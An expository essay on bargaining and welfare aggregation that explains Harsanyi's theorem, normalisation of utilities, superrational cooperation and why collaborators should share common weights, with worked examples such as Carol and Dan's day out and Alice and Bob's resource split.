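# How cooperating agents should weight one another's utility functions

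## Utility functions, cooperation and the question of weights

Agents with different goals can often all get more of what they want if each spends some effort on the others' goals. Economists call the surplus gains from trade, and it does not require anyone to be kind. It does depend on how much each agent helps. Agents who help only when it requires almost no sacrifice may miss much of the surplus, and an agent who helps too readily may end up worse off than if she had not cooperated. How much weight agents should give one another's goals is an old question in welfare economics and bargaining theory, and it has come up again in recent work on cooperation between agents who cannot communicate.

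*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes two agents who live too far apart ever to meet or communicate, though each cares about what happens in the other's world. One wants only to reduce involuntary suffering, and very little suffering remains where he lives. The other wants art and interesting things to exist. Her world already has most of what could interest her, but it also contains wars, loneliness and blood sports. Both face diminishing returns at home. The suffering reducer can gain 1 unit of utility by reducing the remaining suffering in his world, or he can build a happy society full of art and science, which gives agents like her 100 units. Suppose that she likewise can gain 1 unit for herself or provide 100 for agents like him. If each helps the other, each gives up 1 unit and gains 100.

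With numbers like these, even someone who counted the other agent's utility at a fiftieth of his own would do the favour. But if the choice were between 1 for himself and 1.1 for her, he would do it if he counted her utility in full, but not if he counted it at nine tenths. The choice also depends on how her units of utility compare with his, and Oesterheld assumes at this stage that such comparisons are possible. That is a large assumption, for reasons that depend on what the numbers represent.

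### Utility functions and their units

A utility function, in the sense John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the term in the 1940s, assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. They proved that such a function exists for any agent whose preferences meet a few conditions. The agent must be able to rank any two gambles, and her rankings must never run in a circle. Mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, must not change which of them she prefers. And no outcome can be so good or so bad that a small enough probability of it could never be outweighed.

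If Carol likes a day at the sea best, a day in the park next, and a day at home least, we can give the sea a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. The park's utility is then the chance of a day at the sea, with home as the alternative, that she would find exactly as good as a certain day in the park. If that chance is 70%, the park has a utility of 0.7.

The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. Assigning 100 to the sea, 70 to the park and 0 to home predicts the same choices in every gamble, as does adding 5 to each number. In general, if *u* represents an agent's preferences, then so does *au* + *b* for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise differ in their zero point and in the size of a degree, and neither is the true temperature scale. Oesterheld notes that *u*, 100*u* and 0.01*u* all describe the same agent, and that none of them is a more natural choice than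 the others.

This does no harm while Carol decides alone, but it matters once someone adds her utility function to another person's. Suppose Dan has the opposite ranking, with 1 for home, 0.6 for the park and 0 for the sea, and the two of them spend the day together.

| | Sea | Park | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol's utility, *u* | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Dan's utility, *v* | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| *u* + *v* | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
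| 100*u* + *v* | 100 | 70.6 | 1 |

The plain sum is highest for the park. If we express Carol's utilities in a unit a hundred times smaller, the sum is highest for the sea, although neither person's preferences have changed. Multiplying *u* by 100 has the same effect whether we do it to change units or because we think Carol should count for more. A weight, the number by which we multiply an agent's utility function before adding it to the others, therefore has no meaning until the units are fixed. A rule that fixes them is called a *normalisation*.

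The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions exclude some people. Oesterheld gives the example of someone with lexical priorities, for whom no amount of one good could make up for the slightest loss of another. He sets these preferences aside, arguing that under uncertainty such a person will usually act as if only her top priority counted.

### Comparing outcomes

An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Tossing a coin between the sea and home is not Pareto optimal for Carol and Dan, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5 and both would prefer the park. Going to the sea for certain is Pareto optimal, even though it is the worst day Dan can have. Pareto optimality rules out waste, but it does not require an outcome to be fair.

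The *disagreement point* is the list of utilities that the agents get if they do not reach a compromise. If Carol and Dan toss a coin whenever they cannot agree, their disagreement point is 0.5 for each.

An agent's *gains from cooperation* are its utility under the compromise minus its utility at the disagreement point. If Carol and Dan settle on the park, Carol gains 0.2 and Dan gains 0.1. Her 0.2 and his 0.1 are in different units, so it does not follow that Carol gains twice as much as Dan.

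Another condition is that the agents' utility functions are *additively separable*, meaning that each is a sum of separate contributions, one from each agent's action. With two agents who take actions *a* and *b*, the utility has the form *f*(*a*) + *g*(*b*). Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible has such a utility function, because the lives that one agent makes possible add to the total whatever the other agent does. Oesterheld's counterexample is someone who wants at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, to exist somewhere, and who has no use for a second. Whether a new proof is worth anything to her depends on whether another agent has already found one.

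Separability makes cooperation much simpler, since an agent can benefit another without knowing what everyone else is doing. It often fails among people who share a planet. For example, the value of swerving depends on whether the oncoming driver swerves too. Separability is a more natural assumption for agents who cannot physically affect one another, though still restrictive. Treutlein (2023) relies on it for many of his results in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, but acknowledges that it excludes some notable value systems, such as caring about the average happiness of all beings.

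### Three grounds for cooperating

A compromise that is better for everyone can still fail, because each agent may do even better by taking the others' help and giving none. For the compromise to hold, something has to make it rational for each agent to do its part.

The most familiar answer is an enforceable agreement. Treutlein defines a bargaining problem as a game in which the players can negotiate a binding agreement and fall back on the disagreement point if they fail to reach one. Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* illustrates what such an agreement could be worth. Deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them, race for control of the first artificial general intelligence. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of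 50 for both. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with the ones that matter least to the ecologists. Tomasik supposes that each side might value this guaranteed outcome at 60. But he also describes the race as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so each side has a reason to cheat unless the agreement can be enforced.

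Repeated dealings can take the place of enforcement. If two agents will meet repeatedly, either can answer a betrayal in one round by withholding help in the next. Tomasik cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the strategies that did well began by cooperating and answered defection with defection. Repetition can replace enforcement only if one agent's actions can influence the other's later actions, and the two distant agents in Oesterheld's case can't influence each other.

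Their reason for cooperating would have to be that their decisions are correlated, arising in such similar ways that one agent's choice is evidence of the other's. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation *superrational*, and Oesterheld explains it through a simplified version of a game that Hofstadter once ran. Twenty participants each get a letter and must answer C or D without consulting anyone. Answering C gives each of the other nineteen participants $2, while answering D gives the participant herself $5. Each cares only about her own bank account, and they all learn from the letter that they reason in similar ways about problems like this one.

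If *k* of the others answer C, a participant gets 2*k* dollars for answering C and 2*k* + 5 for answering D. So D is better by $5 whatever the others do, and standard game theory recommends it. If all twenty follow that advice, each gets $5, whereas each would get 19 × $2 = $38 if all twenty answered C.

Now suppose the other nineteen are exact copies of the participant, in identical surroundings, who decide deterministically. D is still better for any fixed set of answers, but she cannot answer D while her copies answer C. She therefore gets $38 if she answers C and $5 if she answers D. Oesterheld then loosens the assumption gradually. If one copy has forgotten a childhood memory and another reads the letter in a different typeface, all of them will still very likely answer alike. He does not claim that real people are this similar, and he thinks the conditions for superrational cooperation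 mostly fail on Earth.

Hofstadter (1985) argues in *Metamagical Themas* that this does not require one person's choice to influence another's, though to many people it sounds like magic. He compares it to two schoolchildren in distant counties who divide 507 by 13. Both will write 39, though neither has influenced the other. If one child notices a mistake and changes her answer from 49 to 39, she also changes her mind about what the other child has written. In Hofstadter's view, the same holds for people who reason well about the game, if reasoning alone settles the choice between C and D.

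Most participants in Hofstadter's own experiment defected. He wrote to twenty friends, offering $57 each if all cooperated and $19 each if all defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. One defector, Scott Buresh, assumed that the others would think much as he did. He felt like cooperating about a third of the time, so he inferred that about a third of the group would cooperate. He then defected because defecting pays more against any fixed number of cooperators. The result is good evidence that clever people do not generally reason superrationally. It is weaker evidence about what they ought to do, since the argument for cooperating has force only to the extent that the participants' decisions are actually correlated.

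The deeper dispute is whether evidence of this kind should count at all. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what her action causes, and since one participant's answer does not cause anyone else's, she should answer D. Under evidential decision theory, which Treutlein adopts for his model, she should also consider what her action would be evidence for. Most specialists do not side with superrationality here. Oesterheld cites a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers that asked professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem, the standard test case for the two theories. About 30% chose the causal answer and about 20% the evidential one. Oesterheld still finds the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing.

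### Where the weights come in

The donation game gives participants a good reason to cooperate, but it is a poor guide to how much weight they should give one another's interests. Suppose a participant values each dollar of her own at 1 and each dollar of anyone else's at *w*. Answering C is worth 38*w* to her and answering D is worth 5, so she cooperates whenever *w* is above 5/38, or about 0.13. A participant who cares seven times as much about her own money as about anyone else's therefore gives the same answer as one who values everyone's money equally. The participants are also all in the same position, so they don't have to decide who deserves a larger share. When agents differ in their resources, or in how easily others can help them, they have to settle both the weights and the shares.

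Oesterheld's answer is that, to get the full gains from trade, all collaborators should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. A *collaborator* is an agent who takes part in the compromise, and the sum is the *compromise utility function*, which each collaborator puts in place of her own when she decides what to do:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u₁ to uₙ are the collaborators' utility functions and w₁ to wₙ are the weights.

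This thesis combines claims that need separate arguments. The claim that the compromise should be a weighted sum rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The claim that everyone should use the same list of weights, or *common weights*, is about efficiency, and Treutlein later proved a version of it. *Impartial weights* are common weights that come from a rule that does not depend on who is choosing, which is a stronger requirement. If twenty agents all adopted a list that one of them had drawn up to suit herself, their weights would be common but not impartial. With *biased weights*, each agent favors her own utility function or her group's, so each agent or group has a different list.

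The question of weights arises even for those who reject superrationality, because people who sign a binding contract have to decide what their joint effort is for and how much of it each of them gets. In Tomasik's example, the sides settle on equal terms because they are equally likely to win, and he thinks that compromises between unequal sides inevitably favour the stronger one. For repeated dealings, he similarly advises helping other value systems in proportion to their power and withdrawing some of the help if they do not return it. Agents who cooperate through correlated decisions cannot bargain. Each has to work out the weights alone, expecting the others to arrive at the same ones, so a rule with no good reason behind it is of little use.

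### Alice and Bob

A small example from Treutlein, adapted from a case by Stuart Armstrong, can test most proposals about weights. Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5. Each can divide their units between Alice's goals and Bob's. Alice spends *x* units on Bob's goals, and Bob spends *y* units on his own.

Alice's utility is the total the two of them spend on her, (10 − *x*) + (5 − *y*), so every unit is worth the same to her.

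Bob's utility is √(2*x*) + √(2*y*). The square roots follow from assuming that the resources needed to produce each further bit of utility for Bob rise in direct proportion to the utility a spender has already produced for him. The first unit of utility from a given spender takes half a unit of resource, the second takes one and a half, and the third takes two and a half. Producing *s* units of utility therefore takes *s*²/2 units of resource, so *x* units of resource produce √(2*x*) units of utility.

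Both utility functions are additively separable. For Bob, this means returns diminish separately for each spender. If Alice alone spends 8 units on him, he gets a utility of 4. If Alice spends 4 and he spends 4 himself, he gets about 5.66. If his utility were √(2(*x* + *y*)), only total spending would matter, and the value of Alice's help to him would depend on how much he was already spending.

If Alice and Bob do not cooperate, Alice spends all 10 of her units on herself and Bob spends all 5 of his on himself. Alice then gets a utility of 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. This pair of utilities is their disagreement point. It does not show that Alice is better off than Bob, because the scale of each utility function is arbitrary, and Bob's utility would be about 316 if it were counted in hundredths.

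## Why a compromise takes the form of a weighted sum

Agents could combine their utility functions in several ways, such as adding them, multiplying them, or rating each outcome by the utility of whoever likes it least. Oesterheld justifies adding them with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that we ought to maximise everyone's total welfare. The mathematics does not depend on that purpose, and Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, presents the theorem as a result about how a group of rational agents makes decisions, which is closer to what a compromise is.

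The theorem has three premises:

- Each agent maximises expected utility.
- The compromise maximises expected utility too, so a single utility function represents how it ranks gambles.
- If every agent likes gamble P at least as much as gamble Q, the compromise ranks P at least as high as Q. This is the Pareto premise.

It follows that the compromise utility function is a weighted sum of the agents' utility functions, with no negative weights, up to a choice of zero and unit that affects no decision. Harsanyi assumed only that the compromise is indifferent whenever all the agents are. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, notes that this is enough to get a sum but does not rule out negative weights. The stronger Pareto premise is hard to object to in a compromise because, as Oesterheld points out, it requires only that the compromise never give something up to replace P with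 Q when no agent prefers Q.

### The proof for two agents

*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* quotes the philosopher John Broome's complaint that the additive structure "arises from the mathematics, in a not very intuitive fashion". With two agents, the source of the addition is fairly easy to see.

Take Carol and Dan again. Carol's utility is 1 for the sea, 0.7 for the park and 0 for home, while Dan's is 0, 0.6 and 1. Suppose a day at the cinema is worth exactly 0.5 to each of them. Then Carol and Dan are both indifferent between the cinema and a coin toss between the sea and home. Since both like the cinema at least as much as the coin toss, the compromise must rank the cinema at least as high. Both also like the coin toss at least as much as the cinema, so the compromise must rank the two equally. The same reasoning applies whenever two gambles have the same expected utility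 for Carol and the same expected utility for Dan. A gamble's value under the compromise therefore depends only on its expected utilities *c* for Carol and *d* for Dan. Call this value *F*(*c*, *d*).

Now mix two gambles, one with the utilities (*c*, *d*) and the other with (*c*′, *d*′), so that they get the former with probability *p* and the latter otherwise. Carol's expected utility from the mixture is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*c*′, and Dan's is *pd* + (1 − *p*)*d*′. The compromise also maximises expected utility, so it values the mixture at the same average of the two separate values:

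F(pc + (1 − p)c′, pd + (1 − p)d′) = pF(c, d) + (1 − p)F(c′, d′)

If we draw *F* as a height above a map of the attainable utility pairs, this equation means that the height changes at a constant rate along every straight line. The surface must therefore be a flat plane, possibly tilted, with the formula *F*(*c*, *d*) = *w*₁*c* + *w*₂*d* + *k*. The constant *k* adds the same amount to every option, so we can drop it.

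The remaining step is to show that neither weight can be negative. A gamble with a 40% chance of the sea and a 60% chance of home gives Dan 0.6, the same as the park, but gives Carol only 0.4, compared with 0.7 from the park. By the Pareto premise, the compromise must rank the park at least as high as the gamble. The park's value in the compromise minus the gamble's is 0.3*w*₁, so *w*₁ cannot be negative. The same argument works for Dan's weight, using a gamble with a 70% chance of the sea and a 30% chance of home.

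Rating each outcome by the utility of whoever likes it least can lead to a choice that everyone likes less than an alternative. The sea and home would both be rated 0, so a coin toss between them would have an expected rating of 0. If the cinema were worth 0.45 to Carol and Dan each, instead of 0.5, it would be rated 0.45. They would then go to the cinema under this rule, even though both would rather toss the coin.

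Harsanyi's proof contained an error, as Oesterheld mentions in a footnote. Peter Fishburn (1984), Kim Border (1985) and Peter Hammond (1992) later gave correct proofs. Most of the early proofs also assumed that certain combinations of utilities are attainable, but according to Mongin, this assumption is unnecessary.

### What remains open

Harsanyi showed that some list of weights exists, but the premises don't determine the weights, so they don't determine where Carol and Dan should go. With the utilities above, the sum is highest for the sea if Dan's weight is less than half of Carol's, for the park if it is between half and 1.75 times hers, and for home if it is higher still.

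Giving Dan no weight at all is also consistent with the theorem. If the compromise utility function is simply Carol's, then it ranks one option at least as high as another whenever both of them do, so the Pareto premise holds. Oesterheld acknowledges that an agent could satisfy the theorem by assigning positive weight only to her own utility function. One could also require the compromise to rank an option strictly higher than another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The weights can then all be chosen to be positive, but Dan's could still be as small as one millionth.

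The weights may not be unique. If Carol and Dan had the same utility function *u*, the sum would be (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*u*, so we could move any amount of weight from Dan to Carol without changing any decision. We could even make Dan's weight negative this way, which is why the theorem guarantees only that *some* suitable list has no negative weights. In the proof, all attainable utility pairs would lie on one diagonal line, and many differently tilted surfaces pass through that line. The choice among these weights doesn't affect what the compromise recommends, but it does mean that we can't infer an agent's influence from her weight when others share her values.

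### Acting without knowing the others' plans

A weighted sum has a practical advantage for agents who can't communicate. Oesterheld proves that if the agents' utility functions are additively separable, then so is the compromise utility function. Suppose that two agents take actions *a* and *b*, and that their utility functions are *f*₁(*a*) + *g*₁(*b*) and *f*₂(*a*) + *g*₂(*b*). We can then sort the terms of the weighted sum by action:

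U = [w₁f₁(a) + w₂f₂(a)] + [w₁g₁(b) + w₂g₂(b)]

The choice of *a* affects only the first bracket, and the choice of *b* affects only the second. So each agent can maximise her own bracket without knowing what the other is doing, and together they maximise the whole sum.

For example, suppose Alice, with 10 units of resources, has a weight of 1 and Bob, with 5 units, has a weight of 2. Alice's part of the sum is (10 − *x*) + 2√(2*x*), where *x* is what she spends on Bob. Spending slightly more on Bob lowers the first term by 1 per unit and raises the second by 2/√(2*x*) per unit. These rates are equal at *x* = 2, so Alice should spend 2 units on Bob. Bob's part is (5 − *y*) + 2√(2*y*), where *y* is what he spends on himself, so by the same calculation he should choose *y* = 2. Alice ends up with a utility of 11 and Bob with 4, compared with 10 and about 3.16 if they do not cooperate. To choose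 *x*, Alice needs to know Bob's utility function and the weights, but not *y*.

With a weight of 1 on each utility function, the same calculation gives *x* = *y* = 0.5. Alice then gets 14 and Bob gets 2, so Bob would do better not to cooperate. This compromise satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises, because none of them involves the disagreement point.

Other ways of combining utilities are harder to split into separate decisions for each agent. Suppose Alice and Bob want to make the smaller of their two gains from cooperation as large as possible, counting the gains in the units given. Alice should then spend about 2.1 units on Bob if he spends 2 on himself, but about 3.2 if he spends only 1, so she has to predict his choice to make her own.

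Even a weighted sum does not help much when the agents' utility functions are not separable. If Bob's utility were √(2(*x* + *y*)), the sum would depend only on the total that the two of them spend on him, so it would not determine how they should split that total. Oesterheld illustrates the problem with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter from a trillionaire. If exactly five of them reply within 48 hours, those five get a billion dollars each. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. They cannot communicate and may not share the prize afterwards.

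Since all twenty people are in the same position, the natural compromise utility function is the total amount of money they win, which is 5 billion if exactly five people reply and 0 otherwise. But they already knew that exactly five people should reply. The difficulty is deciding which five, because if they all reason alike and make the same definite choice, either all twenty reply or none do.

In Oesterheld's solution, each person independently replies with probability *p*. There are 15,504 ways to pick five people out of twenty, so the chance of success is 15,504 × *p*⁵(1 − *p*)¹⁵. This is highest where 5/*p* = 15/(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 1/4. The twenty then have about a 20% chance of winning the money, and each has about a 5% chance of being among the winners. If they could coordinate, they could draw lots to choose five people who would win for certain, giving each person a 25%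 chance. Replying at random is better than all replying or none replying, but the lack of coordination costs them four fifths of the expected prize.

### Why the compromise should maximise expected utility

Assuming that the agents' compromise maximises expected utility goes further than assuming that each agent does, because the compromise is not anybody's own preference. Oesterheld makes this further assumption from the start by looking for a compromise *utility function*, and he acknowledges that it is an assumption.

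Part of the conclusion holds without it. Because agents can randomise, the utility pairs they can reach form a convex region. Through any Pareto optimal point, we can draw a straight line that touches this region without cutting into it. The slope of this line gives weights for which no other point has a higher weighted sum. Treutlein uses this to translate outcomes into weights. So agents who reach a Pareto optimal outcome by any method, including haggling, act as if they had maximised some weighted sum, though the weights could differ from one decision to the next.

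Agents have good reason to avoid such shifting weights. Suppose Carol and Dan face a choice that depends on a coin toss. After heads, they can give either 0.3 units of utility to Carol or 0.2 to Dan. After tails, they can give either 0.2 to Carol or 0.3 to Dan. If the compromise counts Dan double after heads and Carol double after tails, Dan gets 0.2 after heads and Carol gets 0.2 after tails, so each expects 0.1 before the toss. If it weighted them equally in both cases, Carol would get 0.3 after heads and Dan would get 0.3 after tails, so each would expect 0.15. Both would therefore choose the constant weights in advance. An agent who maximises the expectation of a single compromise utility function automatically has constant weights.

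I take this to be the best argument for the premise, but it does not compel everyone.

 

Mongin reports that decision theorists now dispute whether rationality requires the condition about mixtures, on which expected utility rests. Critics since the economist Maurice Allais have attacked it both as a norm and as a description of behaviour. For example, someone might prefer a coin toss between the sea and home to either one for certain, because the toss gives both people a chance. No weighted sum can express that preference. The theorem also assumes that the agents agree on the probabilities, and it fails if they don't.

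Less depends on the condition that rules out lexical priorities. Mongin shows, for a version of the theorem that covers every possible list of utility functions, that if the compromise violates this condition, an option with a strictly higher weighted sum is still better, but something other than the sum may break ties. For instance, the compromise could follow Carol whenever she has a preference and follow Dan only when she is indifferent.

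Broome has drawn attention to another assumption, that the compromise can rank any two options. Some options are better for Carol and worse for Dan, so anyone who ranks them all must already be willing to weigh her gain against his loss. Harsanyi's premises then force the rate of exchange to be the same everywhere. Mongin agrees that the premises contain a hidden assumption of this kind, but doubts that the ranking condition alone contains it. The assumption seems harmless for agents who want to compromise, since they have to trade one agent's gains against another's anyway.

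### Does it matter whether the sum measures welfare?

The best-known objection to Harsanyi's theorem comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that it does not support utilitarianism and called it "primarily a representation theorem", as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount. They write that economists who already disliked utilitarianism tended to accept the objection without examining it further, while those who worked along utilitarian lines made little effort to answer it. Sen's objection became better known after John Weymark surveyed the debate in 1991.

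Carol's utility of 0.7 for the park only describes which gambles she would accept. The park may not give her 70% as much well-being as the sea, since she may just be cautious. Suppose that each person's well-being were the square of their utility. With equal weights, the compromise would prefer a well-being of 0.49 for both Carol and Dan to a well-being of 1 for Carol and 0 for Dan, because the utilities add up to 1.4 in the first case and 1 in the second. A utilitarian would choose the second, because utilitarians maximise total well-being, which is 0.98 in the first case and 1 in the second.

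Harsanyi replied that the real purpose of studying choices under risk is to find out how much importance a person assigns to different things. Mongin finds that the evidence on the whole does not support this, and thinks that only a normative argument could connect the two. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by arguing that terms like "well-being" never had a quantitative meaning precise enough for us to ask whether utility measures well-being correctly, and that Harsanyi therefore went as far towards defending utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that a reply by Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he finds their proposal unsatisfactory on normative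 grounds.

A compromise does not depend on resolving this dispute. Alice joins because she expects to get more of what she wants, and her utility function represents what she wants through the gambles she would accept. Her reason for joining is the same whether or not the function also measures how well her life goes. The suffering reducer in Oesterheld's example might not benefit personally from the compromise at all. The objection would matter if someone defended particular weights as showing equal concern for everyone's welfare, or relied on Harsanyi's other argument, in which an impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being anyone.

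Sen had another complaint, which is more serious for agents who want to compromise. Harsanyi's theorem takes one list of utility functions as given, so the weights could be different for every list. Sen wanted weights that do not depend on the utility functions they are applied to. Mongin showed how to get them by considering a rule that produces a compromise for every possible list of utility functions and ranks any two options using only the utilities of those two options. If such a rule satisfies the Pareto premise and always maximises expected utility, the same weights apply to every list.

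But with fixed weights, a rule like this is as sensitive to the choice of units as the plain sum of Carol's and Dan's utilities was. Mongin also proves that if we require the compromise to stay the same however we rescale each agent's utility function, one agent must get her way whenever she has a strict preference. The proof assumes that at least three outcomes can differ freely in utility, and that the compromise favours anything that is better for someone and worse for nobody. One agent has to prevail because if two agents with positive weights disagreed, we could always reverse the decision by changing the units of one agent's utility function.

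Agents who want their compromise to depend only on preferences, and who do not want a dictator, therefore have to drop some other requirement. The obvious candidate is the requirement that a comparison between two options depend only on how the agents feel about those two. Scaling each agent's utilities so that their best outcome gets 1 and their worst gets 0 violates this requirement, because how much the park counts for Carol then depends on how she feels about the sea and home.

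### Small violations of the Pareto premise

Real collaborators know one another's preferences only roughly, so they will sometimes choose an option that everyone likes less than some alternative. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, asks how much of Harsanyi's conclusion still holds when such violations are small. He lets the compromise rank Q above P even when every agent likes P at least as much, as long as Q's compromise utility exceeds P's by at most ε. He proves that there is then a single weighted sum of the agents' utilities, with non-negative weights, that is within ε/2 of the compromise utility for every option. Conversely, any function this close to such a sum satisfies the relaxed premise.

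The factor of one half comes from adding a constant to the weighted sum. The gap between the compromise utility function and a well-chosen weighted sum varies by at most ε across all options, so a suitable constant centres the gap on zero and keeps it within ε/2 in either direction. If there are finitely many outcomes, the distance to the nearest weighted sum is exactly half of the largest violation.

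One of Nascimento's examples, adapted from Weymark, has three outcomes. One agent wants A, and the other wants anything except A, so both are indifferent between B and C. Suppose the compromise nevertheless assigns 0 to A, 0.9 to B and 1 to C. The largest violation is 0.1, and a weighted sum that assigns 0.95 to both B and C is never off by more than 0.05. If the compromise assigned 0 to B instead, the violation would be 1, the whole range of the compromise utility function, and the nearest weighted sum would fit no better than a constant. Whether ε is small therefore depends on its size relative to that range.

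If a weighted sum is within ε/2 of the compromise utility function everywhere, an agent who picks the option with the highest weighted sum loses at most ε of compromise utility compared with the best option. Nascimento also considers collaborators who follow a unanimous preference only if each agent's preference is strong enough to pass a threshold. With finitely many outcomes, the gap between the compromise utility function and the weighted sum varies by at most the weighted sum of the thresholds, so the same uncertainty about an agent matters more when that agent has a larger weight.

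The approximate result is less useful for detecting whether the compromise has left somebody out. Suppose the compromise copies one agent's utility function and ignores a second agent even when the first is indifferent. This violates the requirement to prefer whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody. Yet in an example of Nascimento's, it satisfies the relaxed requirement for every positive ε, because giving the second agent a weight of ε or less would hardly change the sum.

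## Why all collaborators should use the same weights

Harsanyi's theorem applies to one compromise utility function at a time, so two collaborators could satisfy it with different ones. Alice could maximise a sum that weights her own utility function ten times as heavily as Bob's, while Bob maximises one that favours his own just as much. Oesterheld argues against such biased weights, even though they would give each agent some of the benefits of cooperation while letting her mostly pursue her own goals. He considers this issue crucial because the more weight an agent gives to the others' utility functions, the more cooperation should change what she does.

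### Trading again

If agents decide in correlated ways, an agent who tilts the weights towards her own values should expect the others to tilt theirs too. Oesterheld's first argument against tilting the weights extends the argument for cooperating at all. After a compromise with tilted weights, the agents still maximise different utility functions, so they could all gain by trading again. He thinks they could keep compromising until all their compromise utility functions approach some impartially weighted sum.

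The philosopher Toby Ord complains that much of the spending by charities that campaign for and against gun control cancels out. Both sides could withdraw the same amount and give it to a cause they agree on, such as aid to poor countries, without changing the balance between them.

Oesterheld's second argument is that collaborators who give each other's utility any less weight than their own will pass up some small gains from cooperation. Suppose that two collaborators in symmetrical positions each choose between taking *x* for themselves and giving the other slightly more than *x*. Both do better if both give. But if each weights the other's utility at nine tenths of her own, neither will give up 10 units to provide 11, because each counts those 11 as only 9.9. Both then get 10 when they could have had 11.

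Oesterheld adds that the two agents' behaviour, taken together, is irrational in the von Neumann–Morgenstern sense. Their choices in this example form a cycle, which no single utility function can represent. The first agent chooses 10 for herself over 11 for the second agent, which is clearly better than 10 for the second agent. The second agent chooses 10 for himself over 11 for the first, which is clearly better than 10 for the first.

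However, a slight bias does little damage. Suppose that in every round each agent can either keep 1 unit or give the other *t* units, where *t* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Agents who never give average 1 unit per round. Agents who weight each other's utility as much as their own give whenever *t* is above 1, and they average 1.25. If they weight each other's utility at four fifths of their own, they give only when *t* is above 1.25, but they still average about 1.23, or 94% of the possible gain, because the few trades they miss are the least valuable ones. If they weight it at one half, they never give and gain nothing.

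Oesterheld was only moderately confident that every compromise with biased weights is Pareto suboptimal, and he acknowledged that he had no formal proof.

### Treutlein's theorem

Treutlein later gave a proof for agents whose utility functions are additively separable. Each agent then has an individual frontier, made up of the best combinations of contributions that she can make to everyone's utility. The theorem has two parts:

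- If all agents use the same list of weights, with every weight positive, and each maximises the weighted sum of her own contributions, the outcome is Pareto optimal.
- If the individual frontiers are smooth and any two agents use different lists, the outcome is not Pareto optimal.

Two lists count as the same here if one is a multiple of the other, since doubling every weight changes no decision.

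With separable utility functions, agents who each maximise their own part of a weighted sum together maximise the whole. No one could then do better without someone else doing worse, because such a change would raise the sum, which is already at its maximum.

The second part depends on rates of exchange, which economists call marginal rates of substitution. Suppose Alice can give up one unit of her own utility to provide one more for Bob, while Bob can give up one unit of his to provide three more for Alice. If each gives up the same small amount for the other, Bob is as well off as before, and Alice gains about three times what she gives up. They can share this surplus so that both are better off. The same kind of swap is possible whenever their rates differ.

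An agent who maximises a weighted sum shifts effort between goals until the rate at which she can trade one for another matches her weights. On smooth frontiers, agents with different weights therefore stop at different rates and miss a swap that would benefit them. Treutlein proves that the weights must match by starting from a Pareto optimal outcome. Any such outcome maximises some weighted sum, and because the utility functions are separable, each agent's contribution must maximise that same sum among the contributions she could make. A smooth frontier has only one slope at each point, so only one list of weights fits each contribution, and every agent must be using the same list.

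### The frontier for Alice and Bob

We can calculate the loss exactly in the example of Alice, who has 10 units of resources, and Bob, who has 5. Suppose an agent puts *r* times as much weight on Bob's utility function as on Alice's. Producing *s* units of utility for Bob takes *s*²/2 units of resource, so the marginal unit of utility takes *s* units of resource. Each unit of resource produces 1 unit of utility for Alice. The agent should therefore use resources for Bob until *s* equals *r*, which takes *r*²/2 units.

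If Alice and Bob both use the ratio *r*, they spend *r*² on Bob in total, and the rest goes to Alice:

Alice's utility = 15 − r²

Bob's utility = 2r

These formulas hold up to *r* = √10, or about 3.16, where Bob spends everything he has on himself. Alice gets more than the 10 she would have without cooperation if *r* is below √5, or about 2.24. Bob gets more than the 3.16 he would have without cooperation if *r* is above √10/2, or about 1.58. So both gain at any common ratio between 1.58 and 2.24.

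Now let Alice use the ratio *r*₁ and Bob the ratio *r*₂. Bob gets *r*₁ + *r*₂, and Alice gets 15 − (*r*₁² + *r*₂²)/2. If both used the average of the two ratios instead, Bob would get the same and Alice would get (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²/4 more.

| | Alice's ratio | Bob's ratio | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 0 | 3.16 or more | 10 | 3.16 |
| Biased weights | 1 | 2.84 | 10.47 | 3.84 |
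| Common weights | 1.92 | 1.92 | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Common weights, low ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 14.75 | 1 |
| Common weights, high ratio | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

A ratio of 1 is not neutral, because the unit of Bob's utility function is arbitrary. The weights in the second row are biased because Alice gives Bob's utility less weight than he does. Both still gain from cooperating. But giving Bob a little more utility reduces Alice's by 1 per unit if she provides it and by 2.84 per unit if he does. Shifting the work from Bob to Alice therefore leaves her 1.84 better off per unit at first, and this benefit falls steadily to zero as their rates converge. By the time Alice has taken over 0.92 units, her gain from cooperation has risen by about 0.85, from 0.47 to 1.31, while Bob's has stayed the same.

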